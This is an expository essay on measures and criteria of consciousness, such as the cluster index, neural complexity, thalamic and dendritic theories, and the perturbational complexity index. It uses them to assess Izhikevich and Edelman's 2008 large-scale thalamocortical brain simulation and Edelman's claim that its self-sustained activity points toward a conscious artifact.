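*I*(*X*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *H*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *H*(*X*)

If the units are independent, the integration is zero. The more they constrain one another, the higher it gets.

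The cluster index of a subset *S* is its integration divided by its mutual information with the rest of the system:

*CI*(*S*) = *I*(*S*) / *MI*(*S*; *X* − *S*)

Suppose that units 1 and 2 are in the same state 95 percent of the time. Unit 3 is in the same state as unit 2 for 60 percent of the time, regardless of unit 1's state. Each unit is on half the time. The integration of units 1 and 2 is 0.71 bits, and the pair shares only 0.029 bits with unit 3, so its cluster index is about 25. The integration of units 2 and 3 is 0.029 bits, and that pair shares 0.71 bits with unit 1, so its index is 0.04. Of these two pairs, only units 1 and 2 form a functional cluster.

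A subset counts as a functional cluster if its index is well above 1 and no smaller subset inside it has a higher index. Larger subsets tend to have more integration because they contain more units, so researchers compare each index with the value for a uniform system of the same size, in which no cluster should stand out.

The index can't be calculated for the 2008 model as a whole. The simulated network has no surroundings, so if *S* is the entire network, it has nothing to share information with and the calculation requires dividing by zero. The network is isolated only because Izhikevich and Edelman gave it no input. The index can more usefully test whether some part of the network stands out from the rest. Even then, the model can't show that the core lies in the thalamocortical system rather than elsewhere, because it has no cerebellum or basal ganglia for comparison.

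### Measuring complexity

A functional cluster may still be monotonous, as when all its neurons fire and fall silent together. Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman introduced neural complexity in 1994 to distinguish such a system from one whose parts do different things and still affect one another. A convenient version is

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ<sub>i</sub> *H*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | rest)

The last term is the entropy that unit *i* still has when the states of all the other units are known. Complexity is therefore the system's entropy minus this remaining entropy for every unit.

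Three small systems show how this works. Each has three units, and each unit is on half the time. In the first system, the units are independent. In the second, they are always all on or all off. In the third, units 1 and 2 are independent, and unit 3 is on when exactly one of them is on, so the number of active units is always even, a rule known as parity.

| System | *H*(*X*) | Σ *H*(*x<sub>i</sub>* \| rest) | Integration *I*(*X*) | Complexity *C*(*X*) |
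|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Identical copies | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Parity | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The independent units have the most entropy, but all of it is private, so their complexity is zero. The identical copies have no private entropy, but they have only two possible states as a system. The parity system has four possible states, and any two of its units determine the third. It has less integration than the copies but twice the complexity. The hypothesis has two parts because a brain could score very high on integration just by having all its neurons do the same thing.

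A little algebra shows how complexity and integration are related:

*C*(*X*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *MI*(*x<sub>i</sub>*; rest) − *I*(*X*)

In both the copies and the parity system, each unit shares 1 bit with the other two, for a total of 3 bits. Integration is 2 bits for the copies and 1 bit for the parity system, so subtracting it from the total leaves complexities of 1 and 2 bits. Complexity is high when each unit shares a lot of information with the rest of the system but the system as a whole has little redundancy.

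### What the 2008 results can and cannot settle

Izhikevich and Edelman report neither a cluster index nor a complexity value in their main text. This is a little surprising, because Edelman had helped develop both measures and the simulation produced the data needed to calculate them. None of the published results is a good substitute, though some may look like one.

The simulated fMRI signal is too slow to show whether a dynamic core forms. The fastest cycles left after filtering take 10 seconds, and the core is supposed to form within hundreds of milliseconds, so it could form and dissolve dozens of times in one cycle without showing up. This signal is the easiest to mistake for evidence of a core, because Izhikevich and Edelman describe it as showing "multiple anticorrelated functional clusters". They use the term loosely, for regions whose slow signals are correlated.

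The negative correlations also don't separate clusters in the information-theoretic sense. For two signals with a joint normal distribution and a correlation of *r*, the mutual information is −½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*²), which doesn't depend on the sign of *r*. Regions with a correlation of −0.9 share about 1.2 bits, the same as regions with a correlation of 0.9. The cluster index would therefore tend to put two strongly anticorrelated groups of regions in the same cluster.

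The divergence after a single added spike shows that a chain of influence can reach every neuron. A dynamic core needs such chains, but a system can have them with zero integration and complexity. An example is a network of three binary units that update simultaneously. Unit 1 copies the previous state of unit 2, unit 2 copies that of unit 3, and unit 3 turns on if exactly one of units 1 and 2 was on. If an experimenter flips unit 1, all three units differ from the undisturbed run five steps later. But if the eight possible starting states are equally likely, they remain equally likely at every step. The units are then statistically independent at any moment, so integration and complexity are both zero.

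The firing patterns and rhythms are mixed evidence about the network's complexity. Pyramidal cells fire irregularly, so the network has plenty of entropy, and the travelling waves show that neighbouring cells depend on one another. But the strong delta and alpha rhythms across the whole network look more like the uniform slow activity of anaesthesia or deep sleep. The network's complexity is probably not close to zero, but the published results don't show whether it is nearer to that of a waking brain or an anaesthetised one.

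### The limits of neural complexity

The model's calculated complexity would depend on which version of the measure the researcher used. The original 1994 version divides the system into two parts in every possible way, averages the mutual information between the parts for each size of the smaller part, and adds up the averages. With three units, every division separates one unit from the other two. Both the copies and the parity system then score 1 bit, so the original version doesn't distinguish between them, while the convenient version does.

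The choice of variables matters even more. A researcher could describe the 2008 network by its individual spikes, by the number of spikes in each patch of cortex, or by field potentials. These are all descriptions of the same activity, and they can give very different values. Continuous signals such as field potentials cause particular trouble. Researchers usually assume that they follow a normal distribution, because the entropy then depends only on their covariances. For three such signals with the same correlation *r* between each pair, the complexity in bits works out as

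*C* = ½ [3 log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *r*) − log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*) − 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 2*r*)]

This value is 0.4 bits when *r* is 0.5, 1.6 bits when it is 0.9 and 3.2 bits when it is 0.99, and it grows without limit as the signals become identical. Identical binary units scored only 1 bit. A continuous signal can take infinitely many values, so an exact copy of it carries unlimited information. In the 2008 model, a strong delta rhythm shared by many regions could therefore produce a high value for field potentials, even though the measure is meant to give such uniform activity a low score.

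The same assumption can also make the complexity estimate too low. In the parity system, any two units are uncorrelated, so a formula based on covariances would treat all three as independent and give a complexity of zero instead of 2 bits.

High complexity isn't hard to achieve, either. A computer memory of 999,999 independent random bits has zero complexity. Adding one bit that records whether the number of ones is odd or even, as engineers do to detect errors, raises the complexity to 999,999 bits, because any bit can then be worked out from all the others. Few people would think the extra bit made the memory any closer to conscious. The original version of the measure would also give a large value, about 500,000 bits.

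Seth and Edelman accept that high complexity is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The memory example supports the claim that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is difficult to test, because nobody has established how much complexity is required, and a figure in bits means little unless we know the variables, time scale and number of units used to calculate it. Comparisons between two states of one network, measured in the same way, are much more informative than a single value.

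Mutual information also has no direction. It is the same from *A* to *B* as from *B* to *A*, and it can be high when neither affects the other and both receive the same input. A high cluster index is therefore consistent with reentry but doesn't demonstrate it. That takes an intervention, such as cutting the connections in Darwin VIII. (Perturbational complexity, which clinicians estimate from a brain's response to a magnetic pulse, is a different measure despite the similar name.)

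### An analysis that would test for a dynamic core

The noise-free second half hour of the 2008 run would provide enough data for a first attempt. Repeating it would take 30 hours on the original cluster. The analysis could go like this:

1. Divide the cortex and thalamus into about 100 patches and count the spikes of each patch in windows of 250 milliseconds. Half an hour contains 7,200 such windows.
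2. Estimate the entropies of groups of patches from these counts. Treating each patch as simply active or quiet would avoid the problems of continuous signals, but even 20 patches would then have more than a million joint states, far too many for 7,200 windows. A practical approach would be to use covariances for the large groups and check the results against exact calculations for small ones.
3. Search for subsets with a high cluster index. A hundred patches have about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets, so the program would have to start with strongly related pairs and add patches one at a time.
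4. Shift each patch's record by a different random amount of time and repeat the search. This preserves the activity of each patch and destroys the relations between patches, so any index that stays high is an artefact.
5. Calculate the complexity of the best cluster, and compare it with that of an equally large cluster in a version of the network whose activity is much more synchronous.
6. Cut the long-distance connections in one direction, amplify the remaining ones to keep the firing rates the same, and see whether the cluster falls apart.

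The length of the windows in the first step matters a great deal. Windows of a few milliseconds would mostly pick up local gamma rhythms, and windows of several seconds would repeat the problem with the fMRI signal. It would be sensible to try several lengths between 100 and 500 milliseconds. The core's membership is also supposed to change from moment to moment, so averaging over half an hour could blur different clusters together. Grouping the windows by the phase of the delta rhythm and analysing each group separately would reduce this problem.

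The network would fail the first part of the hypothesis if no subset stood out from the shifted records, or if only small patches within a single region did. It would fail the second part if a widespread cluster stood out but was no more complex than its synchronised counterpart. If the network passed both, the sixth step would matter, because a cluster that survived the cuts would be unified by something other than reentry.

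Even if the network passed every step, it would still have nothing to perceive. The natural follow-up would connect its simulated thalamus to a camera and its dopamine system to a signal like Darwin VIII's tone, let it learn, and measure the cluster again while the camera was pointed at something the network had learned to value.

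## Thalamic, cortical and dendritic criteria for consciousness

The dynamic core hypothesis concerns how groups of neurons interact, but leaves open much about which cells and currents make this possible. Other researchers have proposed more specific conditions for consciousness, based on what makes people and animals lose it and on how recordings differ between conscious and unconscious brains. The four that bear directly on the 2008 model concern the nonspecific nuclei of the thalamus, the electrical activity of a waking brain, the switch between waking and sleep, and the way pyramidal cells combine signals from different dendrites.

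The evidence for all four criteria comes from mammals, whose brains share many features that no one has listed as criteria. A model could therefore meet all four and still lack something essential to consciousness, or it might fail one but perform the same function in another way.

### Damage to the thalamus

Someone who loses a large piece of cortex usually stays conscious but may no longer experience certain things, such as colour or movement. Damage to the thalamus, however, can abolish waking consciousness altogether if it destroys the intralaminar nuclei, a group of nonspecific nuclei, on both sides of the brain. *Why it must be consciousness* describes the critical area on each side as about the size of a pencil eraser. According to *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention*, the only other place where damage on both sides has this effect is the arousal system of the brainstem.

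Lesions are imprecise, however. *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* points out that the classical lesions were either incomplete or so broad that they also damaged fibres passing through. Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, add that lesions can cause coma by disconnecting the thalamus from the brainstem's arousal system, so it is hard to tell whether a patient is unconscious because the nuclei are dead or because signals from the brainstem no longer get through. Early experimenters removed most of the thalamus from cats, which still behaved as if awake, although slow waves dominated their EEG at first. If the thalamus were a simple on–off switch for both wakefulness and consciousness, these cats should have been in a coma, though behaving as if awake doesn't show that they were conscious.

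Stimulation provides better evidence, because an experimenter can turn it on and off while keeping everything else the same. Whyte and colleagues review three experiments in which researchers stimulated the central thalamus of macaques under constant anaesthesia. The monkeys began to move voluntarily and respond to their surroundings. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, stimulation also restored the cortex's ability to detect irregularities in sequences of sounds.

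The effect of stimulation depends on its frequency. Pulses at 50 Hz, centred on the central lateral nucleus, an intralaminar nucleus, roused anaesthetised monkeys. Pulses at 10 or 200 Hz made awake monkeys stare vacantly without seeming drowsy. Many neurons in this nucleus fire 40 to 50 times per second during waking, so 50 Hz may work because it imitates their normal activity. The experimenters disagree about where to stimulate. One team used currents of at most 0.2 milliamps and had most success in the central lateral nucleus. The others aimed at a neighbouring nucleus and needed more than 1 milliamp, which may have spread to the central lateral nucleus.

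### Recordings of the human thalamus

Coma and anaesthesia concern whether a person is conscious at all. Researchers have also asked whether the thalamus affects what a person is conscious of, such as whether they see a faint image. In April 2025 Mingsha Zhang's team published a study of five people who already had electrodes deep in their brains as part of treatment for severe headaches. Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness* reports that the participants watched a screen for a flashing icon, designed to be noticed only about half the time, and moved their eyes to show whether they had seen it. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, activity related to awareness was earlier and stronger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus than in its ventral nuclei or the prefrontal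 cortex. Zhang's team concludes that the intralaminar and medial nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

According to the Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik thinks the task may have tracked attention to the icon rather than conscious experience of it. The abstract compares the thalamus only with the prefrontal cortex, so the result doesn't show that the thalamus responds before the visual cortex does.

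An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that visual awareness starts in the thalamus. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* reports a "thalamic awareness potential" in recordings from seven people with electrodes in the thalamus. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, this signal distinguished faces that people saw from faces they missed, but came later than an early EEG sign of visual awareness. The thalamus could still amplify or sustain a signal that starts in the cortex. Its involvement isn't limited to vision, since *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* found thalamic neurons whose firing depended on whether patients felt a touch on the palm.

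### Targeted and diffuse projections

Thalamic neurons can be divided into core and matrix cells by where their axons go. Core cells send strong, targeted signals to the middle layers of the cortex. Matrix cells have weaker effects, but their axons spread widely and end mostly in the superficial layers, with some in the deep ones. Matrix cells predominate in most intralaminar nuclei, including the central lateral nucleus. The 2008 model has nonspecific nuclei, but their axons follow the pattern of a visual relay nucleus, so their neurons are effectively core cells.

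Müller, Munn and colleagues (2023), in *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes*, built a model with both kinds of projection. It has 400 linked units, each with cortical and thalamic populations, and tracks the average firing rate of each population rather than individual spikes. Müller and colleagues imitated the anaesthetic propofol by making inhibition last longer, then stimulated the matrix cells either where they were most common relative to core cells or where they were least common.

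The most informative measure is transfer entropy, the information that one region's past provides about another region's future. It averaged 0.17 in the waking model and 0.08 under simulated propofol. Stimulating the matrix-rich site raised it to 0.21, above the waking level, while stimulating the matrix-poor site raised it only to 0.09. The average cortical firing rate was 3.25 spikes per second in the waking model. It recovered to 2.98 with matrix-rich stimulation but only to 2.40 with matrix-poor stimulation.

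This suggests that the 2008 model's thalamus could not wake its cortex in the same way. Stimulating one of its nonspecific nuclei would directly excite a limited part of the cortex, much as stimulating a relay nucleus would. The effect would still spread, because even one extra spike eventually changes the activity of every neuron in the network, but changing which neurons fire doesn't necessarily make the whole cortex more responsive.

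Müller and colleagues' result also partly reflects how they designed their model. They connected the matrix cells to the entire cortex, so stimulating these cells was likely to have widespread effects. The correlation between the simulated connectivity and human fMRI was 0.44, so the model accounted for about a fifth of the variation. They acknowledge that a model can't rule out mechanisms it leaves out. The evidence is also not fully independent, because several researchers worked on both this model and the review by Whyte and colleagues, and two of them had helped run the experiment on the central lateral nucleus.

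Other researchers question these categories. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* describes the division into core and matrix cells as a useful simplification of gradients. *A two-system theory of sensory-evoked brain responses* notes that cells within a single intralaminar nucleus can have different inputs and outputs, so "nonspecific" cells are not a single type with a single function. This weakens any claim that a model must contain a particular class of nucleus. But it doesn't help the 2008 model much, because that model has no widely spreading thalamic axons of any kind.

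The same paper describes an experiment that would reveal the difference. In cats and monkeys, stimulating the part of the thalamus that relays touch produces a small response in one area of cortex. Stimulating the intralaminar nuclei, a few millimetres away, produces large responses across the cortex. In the 2008 model, stimulating either site would probably produce small, local responses at first. Giving the nonspecific cells diffuse axons should make the response to intralaminar stimulation large and widespread.

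Silencing the thalamus in the trained network would also be useful. *Electrocorticography reveals thalamic control of cortical dynamics following traumatic brain injury* found that, in patients with brain injuries, damage to the thalamus was associated with simple, repetitive activity in the cortex. If the 2008 network's cortical activity stayed just as varied with its thalamus silenced, the simulated thalamus would be doing little of what the real one appears to do.

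### Fast, low-amplitude activity

In *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, Seth, Baars and Edelman (David, not Gerald) list properties for judging whether other animals are conscious. They start with the large difference in EEG between waking and deep sleep. They describe human consciousness as involving widespread, relatively fast, low-amplitude interactions in the thalamocortical system, "driven by current tasks and conditions". They add more than a dozen other properties that researchers could look for in other species, because the usual test, whether someone can accurately report an event, works badly for animals that can't talk.

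The 2008 model does poorly on this criterion. The total electrical signal from its cortex is mostly delta and alpha. Izhikevich and Edelman associate delta with sleep and alpha with "cortical idling", when a region has no particular task. The network also has no current task.

But the total signal may make the network look more uniform than it is, because the local gamma rhythms largely cancel out when summed. The pyramidal cells also fire irregularly, and Destexhe notes that irregular, asynchronous firing resembles recordings from the cortex of awake animals. It would be fairer to calculate what a single scalp electrode would detect and compare that with human EEG.

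"Low-amplitude" is a relative term too. An awake person's EEG has a low amplitude compared with their EEG in deep sleep. The 2008 network has only one known state, so there is no other state to compare it with.

The alpha rhythm is not much of a problem for the model, because people sitting with their eyes closed often have strong alpha activity and are plainly conscious. Müller and colleagues fitted their waking model to recordings of people with closed eyes, and simulated propofol made the alpha activity of two cortical areas less coordinated.

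Delta waves are more worrying because EEG researchers commonly observe that consciousness vanishes when they appear, especially when they are large (Frohlich, Toker and Monti, 2021, *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*). But Frohlich, Toker and Monti also ask whether consciousness among such waves is a paradox, and some findings don't fit this pattern neatly. Stimulating the central lateral nucleus sometimes roused monkeys while slow waves continued in the cortex. In Zhang's study, the link between the thalamus and prefrontal cortex during conscious perception followed the phase of a rhythm between 2 and 8 Hz, which overlaps with delta.

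Fast activity isn't sufficient for consciousness either. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* notes that recordings inside the brain have shown widespread gamma activity during seizures that leave people unconscious. The electrical signature is therefore a useful clue in a healthy brain, where much else changes with it, but a weaker one in a simulation, where a modeller could add or remove a delta rhythm by changing a few parameters.

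### Switching between waking and sleep

A more demanding condition is that the same network produce both waking and sleeping activity, which lets a modeller hold the wiring constant and examine what else changes. Izhikevich and Edelman leave this to future work, suggesting that simulated changes in acetylcholine could induce sleep oscillations. However, the project's application for computing time described the model's ongoing activity as sleep. Without a second state for comparison, it is difficult to say whether that description fits the published network.

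A smaller model had produced both states three years earlier. In *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system*, Hill and Tononi simulated parts of two visual areas and the thalamic and reticular cells connected to them. The model had about 65,000 neurons and 6 million connections, according to the Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep*. In its waking mode, the network fired irregularly and responded selectively to visual stimuli. When Hill and Tononi changed the model to imitate the brain's chemical signals for sleep, it produced slow oscillations, in which the neurons alternated between active "up" states and silent "down" states.

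Hill and Tononi varied the currents to find out what each one did:

- More potassium leaking out of the cells was enough to turn waking into sleep.
- A persistent sodium current was enough to start an up state.
- Potassium currents that grow as the voltage rises, together with the weakening of recently active synapses, ended the up state.
- Connections between cortical cells synchronised the oscillation.

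The 2008 model has rough counterparts for several of these. Its recovery variable opposes continued firing, and its synapses weaken with use. A modeller could also add a potassium leak to the neuron equation. For the regular-spiking cell, a leak with conductance *g* (in nanosiemens) and a reversal potential of −90 mV changes the smallest current that makes the cell fire steadily to

*I*<sub>min</sub> = (12 + *g*)²/2.8 + 30*g*

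in picoamps. Without the leak this is 51.4 pA, as before. With a leak of 1 nanosiemens it rises to about 90 pA, although the resting voltage falls by only 2 mV. A small leak can therefore make a cell much harder to fire, so it seems quite possible that the 2008 network could also switch states. But slow oscillations depend on how the whole network responds, and only a simulation could show whether they would appear.

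If they did, the next step would be to test whether the network responds differently to a pulse in its two states. In people who are awake or dreaming, a magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a complex response that spreads across regions. In deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, the response is simple and soon dies out. Müller and colleagues found a similar difference in a model when they gave one cortical area a 10-millisecond pulse. Under simulated propofol, the local response was about as large as in the waking model, but the response in the rest of the network was roughly a tenth as large.

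The same test would be harder to interpret in the 2008 model, because the network amplifies even a single extra spike. A run with a pulse and a run without one would differ everywhere after half a second. Averaging over many runs from different starting points would separate the consistent response to the pulse from this divergence.

Switching between sleep and waking isn't the same as becoming conscious, though. People are conscious when they dream, and the monkeys that stared into space seemed unaware of their surroundings even though they were awake. Few people would attribute consciousness to Hill and Tononi's model just because it can both sleep and wake. The condition is useful mainly because it provides a second state for comparison.

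### Dendritic integration theory

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum set out dendritic integration theory, which concerns what happens inside individual pyramidal cells, in 2020. In *Dendritic integration theory*, Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) present it as a revival of the older idea that consciousness depends on the cortex and thalamus together, after decades in which researchers mostly overlooked how the two interact.

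Dendritic integration theory concerns large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex. These cells receive some signals, including those that originate in the senses, on dendrites near the cell body. They receive others, including feedback from other cortical areas, on the apical dendrite near the surface of the cortex. According to the theory, consciousness depends on the cell's ability to combine the two streams. Aru and colleagues, quoted in Closer to Truth's *dendritic integration theory*, go further and suggest that consciousness may be "possibly even synonymous with" this integration. Larkum, in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, compares the cells to gates that control how activity spreads through the thalamocortical system.

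Whyte and colleagues describe the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. Signals near the surface of the cortex set off a calcium spike in the apical dendrite.
2. Matrix cells in the thalamus excite the part of the cell between the apical dendrite and the cell body. They do this through metabotropic glutamate receptors, which act indirectly, through chemical signals inside the cell. This excitation allows the calcium spike to affect the cell body.
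3. If signals also reach the lower dendrites within 25 to 30 milliseconds, the cell fires a burst instead of single spikes.
4. The burst excites other cortical cells and the thalamus, which can excite the layer 5 cells again.

The main evidence comes from an anaesthesia experiment by Suzuki and Larkum, who used light to activate the apical dendrites and recorded whether the cell bodies fired. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports that the cell bodies fired strongly when the animals were awake but not when anaesthetised. Blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors, blocking acetylcholine receptors, or inactivating the higher-order thalamus also disconnected the dendrite from the cell body.

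Experiments on perception support the same conclusion. Mice learned to report faint whisker movements, and bursts in layer 5 cells distinguished the movements they reported from those they missed. Activating the cells' apical dendrites made the mice more sensitive, and suppressing either the dendrites or a higher-order part of the thalamus made them less sensitive. The bursts did not appear when the mice responded only for a reward, so the mice's own movement and expectation of a reward probably didn't cause them.

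The 2008 model comes closer to this theory than many large simulations, whose neurons often have no dendrites. Dendritic spikes in the model's pyramidal cells can trigger bursts at the cell body, and background activity affects whether the spikes reach the cell body. This effect is at least similar to the one the theory attributes to the thalamus.

But the network lacks the proposed control mechanism. It has no metabotropic glutamate receptors, and its thalamic axons end mostly in layer 4, where they are poorly placed to control the coupling within layer 5 cells. The model simulates some effects of acetylcholine, but Izhikevich and Edelman don't describe using it to connect or disconnect dendrites. Local dendritic spikes in the model can influence a cell's output, but this doesn't establish that their influence depends on the state of the network, as the theory requires.

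Suzuki and Larkum's experiment would be fairly easy to repeat in the simulation. A modeller could activate the apical compartments of some layer 5 cells and count how often the cell bodies fire, first with the thalamus active and then with it silenced. In the published model, silencing the thalamus would probably reduce the coupling between apical compartments and cell bodies only by reducing background activity. The modeller could test this by replacing the lost thalamic input with an equal amount of excitation from elsewhere.

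*A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* presents a newer model that includes the connection the 2008 model lacks. It links matrix cells with bursting layer 5 cells in a loop, and relates this circuit to conscious perception. The paper also notes that the circuit fits well with several theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Finding the circuit in a brain would therefore not tell us which of those theories is right.

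Suzuki and Larkum's result has a similar weakness. Anaesthetics affect many parts of the brain at once, so the loss of coupling could accompany unconsciousness without causing it. The whisker experiments manipulate the dendrites more directly, but Whyte and colleagues call such rodent research "still in its infancy", and a mouse's lick is only indirect evidence of what it experiences. The claim that integration is synonymous with consciousness also seems too strong. An experimenter could couple the dendrite and cell body of one neuron in a slice of tissue, and hardly anyone would call that neuron conscious. The theory is more plausible as an account of something mammalian brains need to be conscious.

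### Whether the brainstem is enough

These conditions are all based on the assumption that consciousness depends on the cortex and thalamus. The neuroscientist Björn Merker and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argue instead that the upper brainstem is enough for a basic form of consciousness, which for Solms consists mainly of feelings. Merker's best-known evidence comes from children born with almost no cortex, a condition called hydranencephaly. Some of these children smile, laugh, become upset and seem to prefer familiar people. *Types of Consciousness* makes the more moderate claim that cortical theories underestimate the roles of both the brainstem and the thalamus.

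The usual reply is that the brainstem makes consciousness possible by activating the cortex. *Neural representations of the sense of self* describes this view, which goes back to mid-twentieth-century experiments on cats. If this is right, brainstem damage causes coma because the cortex becomes inactive, which is no evidence that the brainstem is conscious by itself. Defenders of the cortex can also point out that some cortical tissue often survives in hydranencephaly, and that the brainstem might produce a smile without any feeling of pleasure.

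This reply explains the coma evidence well but is less convincing about the children. Researchers routinely treat similar behaviour in babies and animals, who also can't say what they feel, as some evidence of feeling. The cortex clearly matters for many of the contents of human consciousness, but it is much harder to settle whether a simple feeling such as pain could exist without it.

The dispute affects how much anyone could learn about consciousness from the 2008 model. Izhikevich and Edelman simulate some of the brainstem's chemical effects but none of its circuits. If Merker and Solms are right, the model leaves out the most important part, and modelling thalamic axons or dendrites more accurately would not make up for it. If the brainstem's role is only to activate the cortex, simulating its effects could be enough.

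Müller and colleagues suggest a way to examine that second possibility. They predict that stimulating the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus whose fibres spread even more widely than those of matrix cells, would affect the cortex much as stimulating the matrix thalamus does. A modeller could add both kinds of diffuse input to the 2008 network and see whether either switches it from slow, uniform activity to a more varied state. Success would support the idea that activation from the brainstem prepares the cortex for consciousness, but would not rule out feelings in the brainstem itself.

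## Whether self-generated activity is evidence of consciousness

Edelman saw the network's ability to keep itself active as a step towards a conscious machine. In the Discover magazine interview *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009), Kruglinski asked when his laboratory would produce its first conscious artifact, and he answered by describing the model he had built with Izhikevich. The simulated brains of the institute's earlier robots "went dark" between signals from the world, but this model fired continually. It also had beta and gamma waves, and a rest state like that of people who aren't thinking of anything. Edelman concluded that it has "lovely properties that are necessary to the idea of a conscious artifact".

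### Edelman's argument

The reasoning about self-generated activity seems to go like this:

1. A conscious brain is active on its own, without waiting for input.
2. Such activity is necessary for consciousness, in an artifact as well as in a brain.
3. The model is active on its own.
4. So the model has one property that a conscious artifact needs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is modest. It doesn't say that the model is conscious, or even that it is close.

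The noise-off experiment supports the claim that the model is active on its own. The claim that consciousness requires such activity is harder to defend. Every brain known to be conscious has self-generated activity, but each also has a blood supply, and few people would infer that a conscious artifact needs one. Edelman's reason for the claim is that a brain with this kind of activity is "already speaking to itself". If he meant reentry, then reentry is the necessary property, and self-generated activity is at most a sign of reentry.

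It is also unclear what counts as activity "on its own". Real synapses produce minis all the time, and a living brain always receives some signals from the body. Nobody knows whether a human brain would keep firing without either. If only activity without noise counts, nobody has shown that conscious brains have it. If activity with noise also counts, the model already had it in its first half hour, while the minis were on. Either way, switching off the noise adds little to the case for consciousness, although it is the most striking part of the experiment.

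The interview also differs from the 2008 paper on two points. Edelman told Kruglinski that the model's anatomy was equivalent to that of a cat brain, but only its local circuits are based on those of cats. He also said that the model has beta and gamma waves like those in an EEG. But Izhikevich and Edelman had found that gamma nearly vanished from the averaged signal, the model's closest equivalent to an EEG, and that the network's main rhythms were alpha and delta. Edelman mentioned neither, and the omission of delta matters more because delta is linked to sleep. The paper is the better guide on both points, since the interview was informal.

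### Activity without evident consciousness

How much should self-generated activity raise anyone's confidence that a system is conscious? Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this:

odds after = odds before × *P*(active | conscious) / *P*(active | not conscious)

Suppose that every conscious brain and 95 percent of unconscious brains are active on their own. Observing such activity then multiplies the odds of consciousness by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 95. If self-generated activity is necessary for consciousness, a network that fell silent without input could not be conscious while silent. The 2008 result therefore removes an objection to the model's being conscious more than it supports the claim that it is.

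The second probability seems high. People woken from deep sleep often report no experience, although their cortex keeps firing between silent periods. Alain Destexhe and Rodrigo Cofré, who study brain activity in such states, told PsyPost, in *Dynamic brain connectivity distinguishes conscious and unconscious states*, that the brain is "still very active" under anaesthesia or in deep sleep.

Even detached pieces of brain tissue can be active. Igor Timofeev and colleagues (2000) cut small slabs of cortex off from the surrounding brain in anaesthetised cats. The slabs were silent most of the time but still produced short periods of firing. Izhikevich and Edelman cite this work when they introduce minis, which may start those periods, so the slabs are spontaneously active but not self-sustained in the strict sense. Brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells, have never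 had a body or senses, but Alysson Muotri's group reported in 2019 that its organoids developed regular waves of activity over several months. Experience in a slab or an organoid is hard to rule out, but the firing alone is weak evidence for it.

Friedman reports that Blue Brain's model of a single column of rat cortex also sustained its own activity after a few stimulations. If self-sustained activity is enough to make a system a candidate for consciousness, then a simulation of one small piece of rat cortex is a candidate.

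### Self-sustained firing under simulated anaesthesia

The best evidence for Edelman's premise comes from a later model. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, simulated 10,000 spiking neurons with random connections. They stimulated the network for 120 milliseconds and measured how long it stayed active afterwards. With settings that represent waking, it kept firing. When they imitated propofol by making inhibitory currents decay more slowly, the firing stopped soon after the stimulus. They could also stop it by strengthening adaptation, to represent deep sleep, or by shortening excitatory currents, to represent drugs that block NMDA receptors.

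A simplified version of the model explains why. Let *H*(*ν*) be the rate at which excitatory cells would fire if the excitatory cells around them were firing at rate *ν* and inhibition had adjusted to match. Activity can hold steady only where

*H*(*ν*) = *ν*

With an inhibitory decay time of 5 milliseconds and weak adaptation, this equation has three solutions: silence, an unstable rate, and a higher stable rate at which the network sustains its own activity. At 7 milliseconds, only silence remains. Near the boundary between these cases, adaptation builds up while the cells fire until the active solution disappears. Adaptation then fades until the active solution returns. The network therefore alternates between active "up" states and silent "down" states, as the brain does in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

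So strictly self-sustained activity may disappear along with consciousness, even though some spontaneous activity continues. This would make Edelman's premise considerably more plausible. But the network represents one small patch of cortex, and in its waking state it sustains its own activity without being a serious candidate for consciousness. Self-sustained activity still looks like at most a necessary condition for consciousness.

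### The perturbational complexity index

Better evidence would come from a measure that changes when people lose consciousness. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, measures how complicated the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is:

1. A researcher stimulates one spot on the cortex many times and records the EEG.
2. The researcher averages the responses and estimates which parts of the cortex produced them. Each part gets a 1 at every moment when its activity differs significantly from its activity before the pulse, and a 0 otherwise.
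3. A compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the resulting table of ones and zeros.
4. The researcher divides this count by roughly what a random table with the same share of ones would give.

In symbols,

PCI = *c* log<sub>2</sub> *L* / (*L* · *H*)

where *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table and *H* is the entropy of one entry, in bits. A response scores low if it stays local and soon dies out, or if every region does the same thing. The index therefore requires both integration and variety, as the dynamic core hypothesis does, but it measures them by intervening.

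Human scores are high in waking and low in deep sleep and under propofol, midazolam or xenon. According to Reppel's *The Mind as a City*, however, ketamine leaves the index steady or raises it. This arguably supports the index, since ketamine can cause vivid hallucinations.

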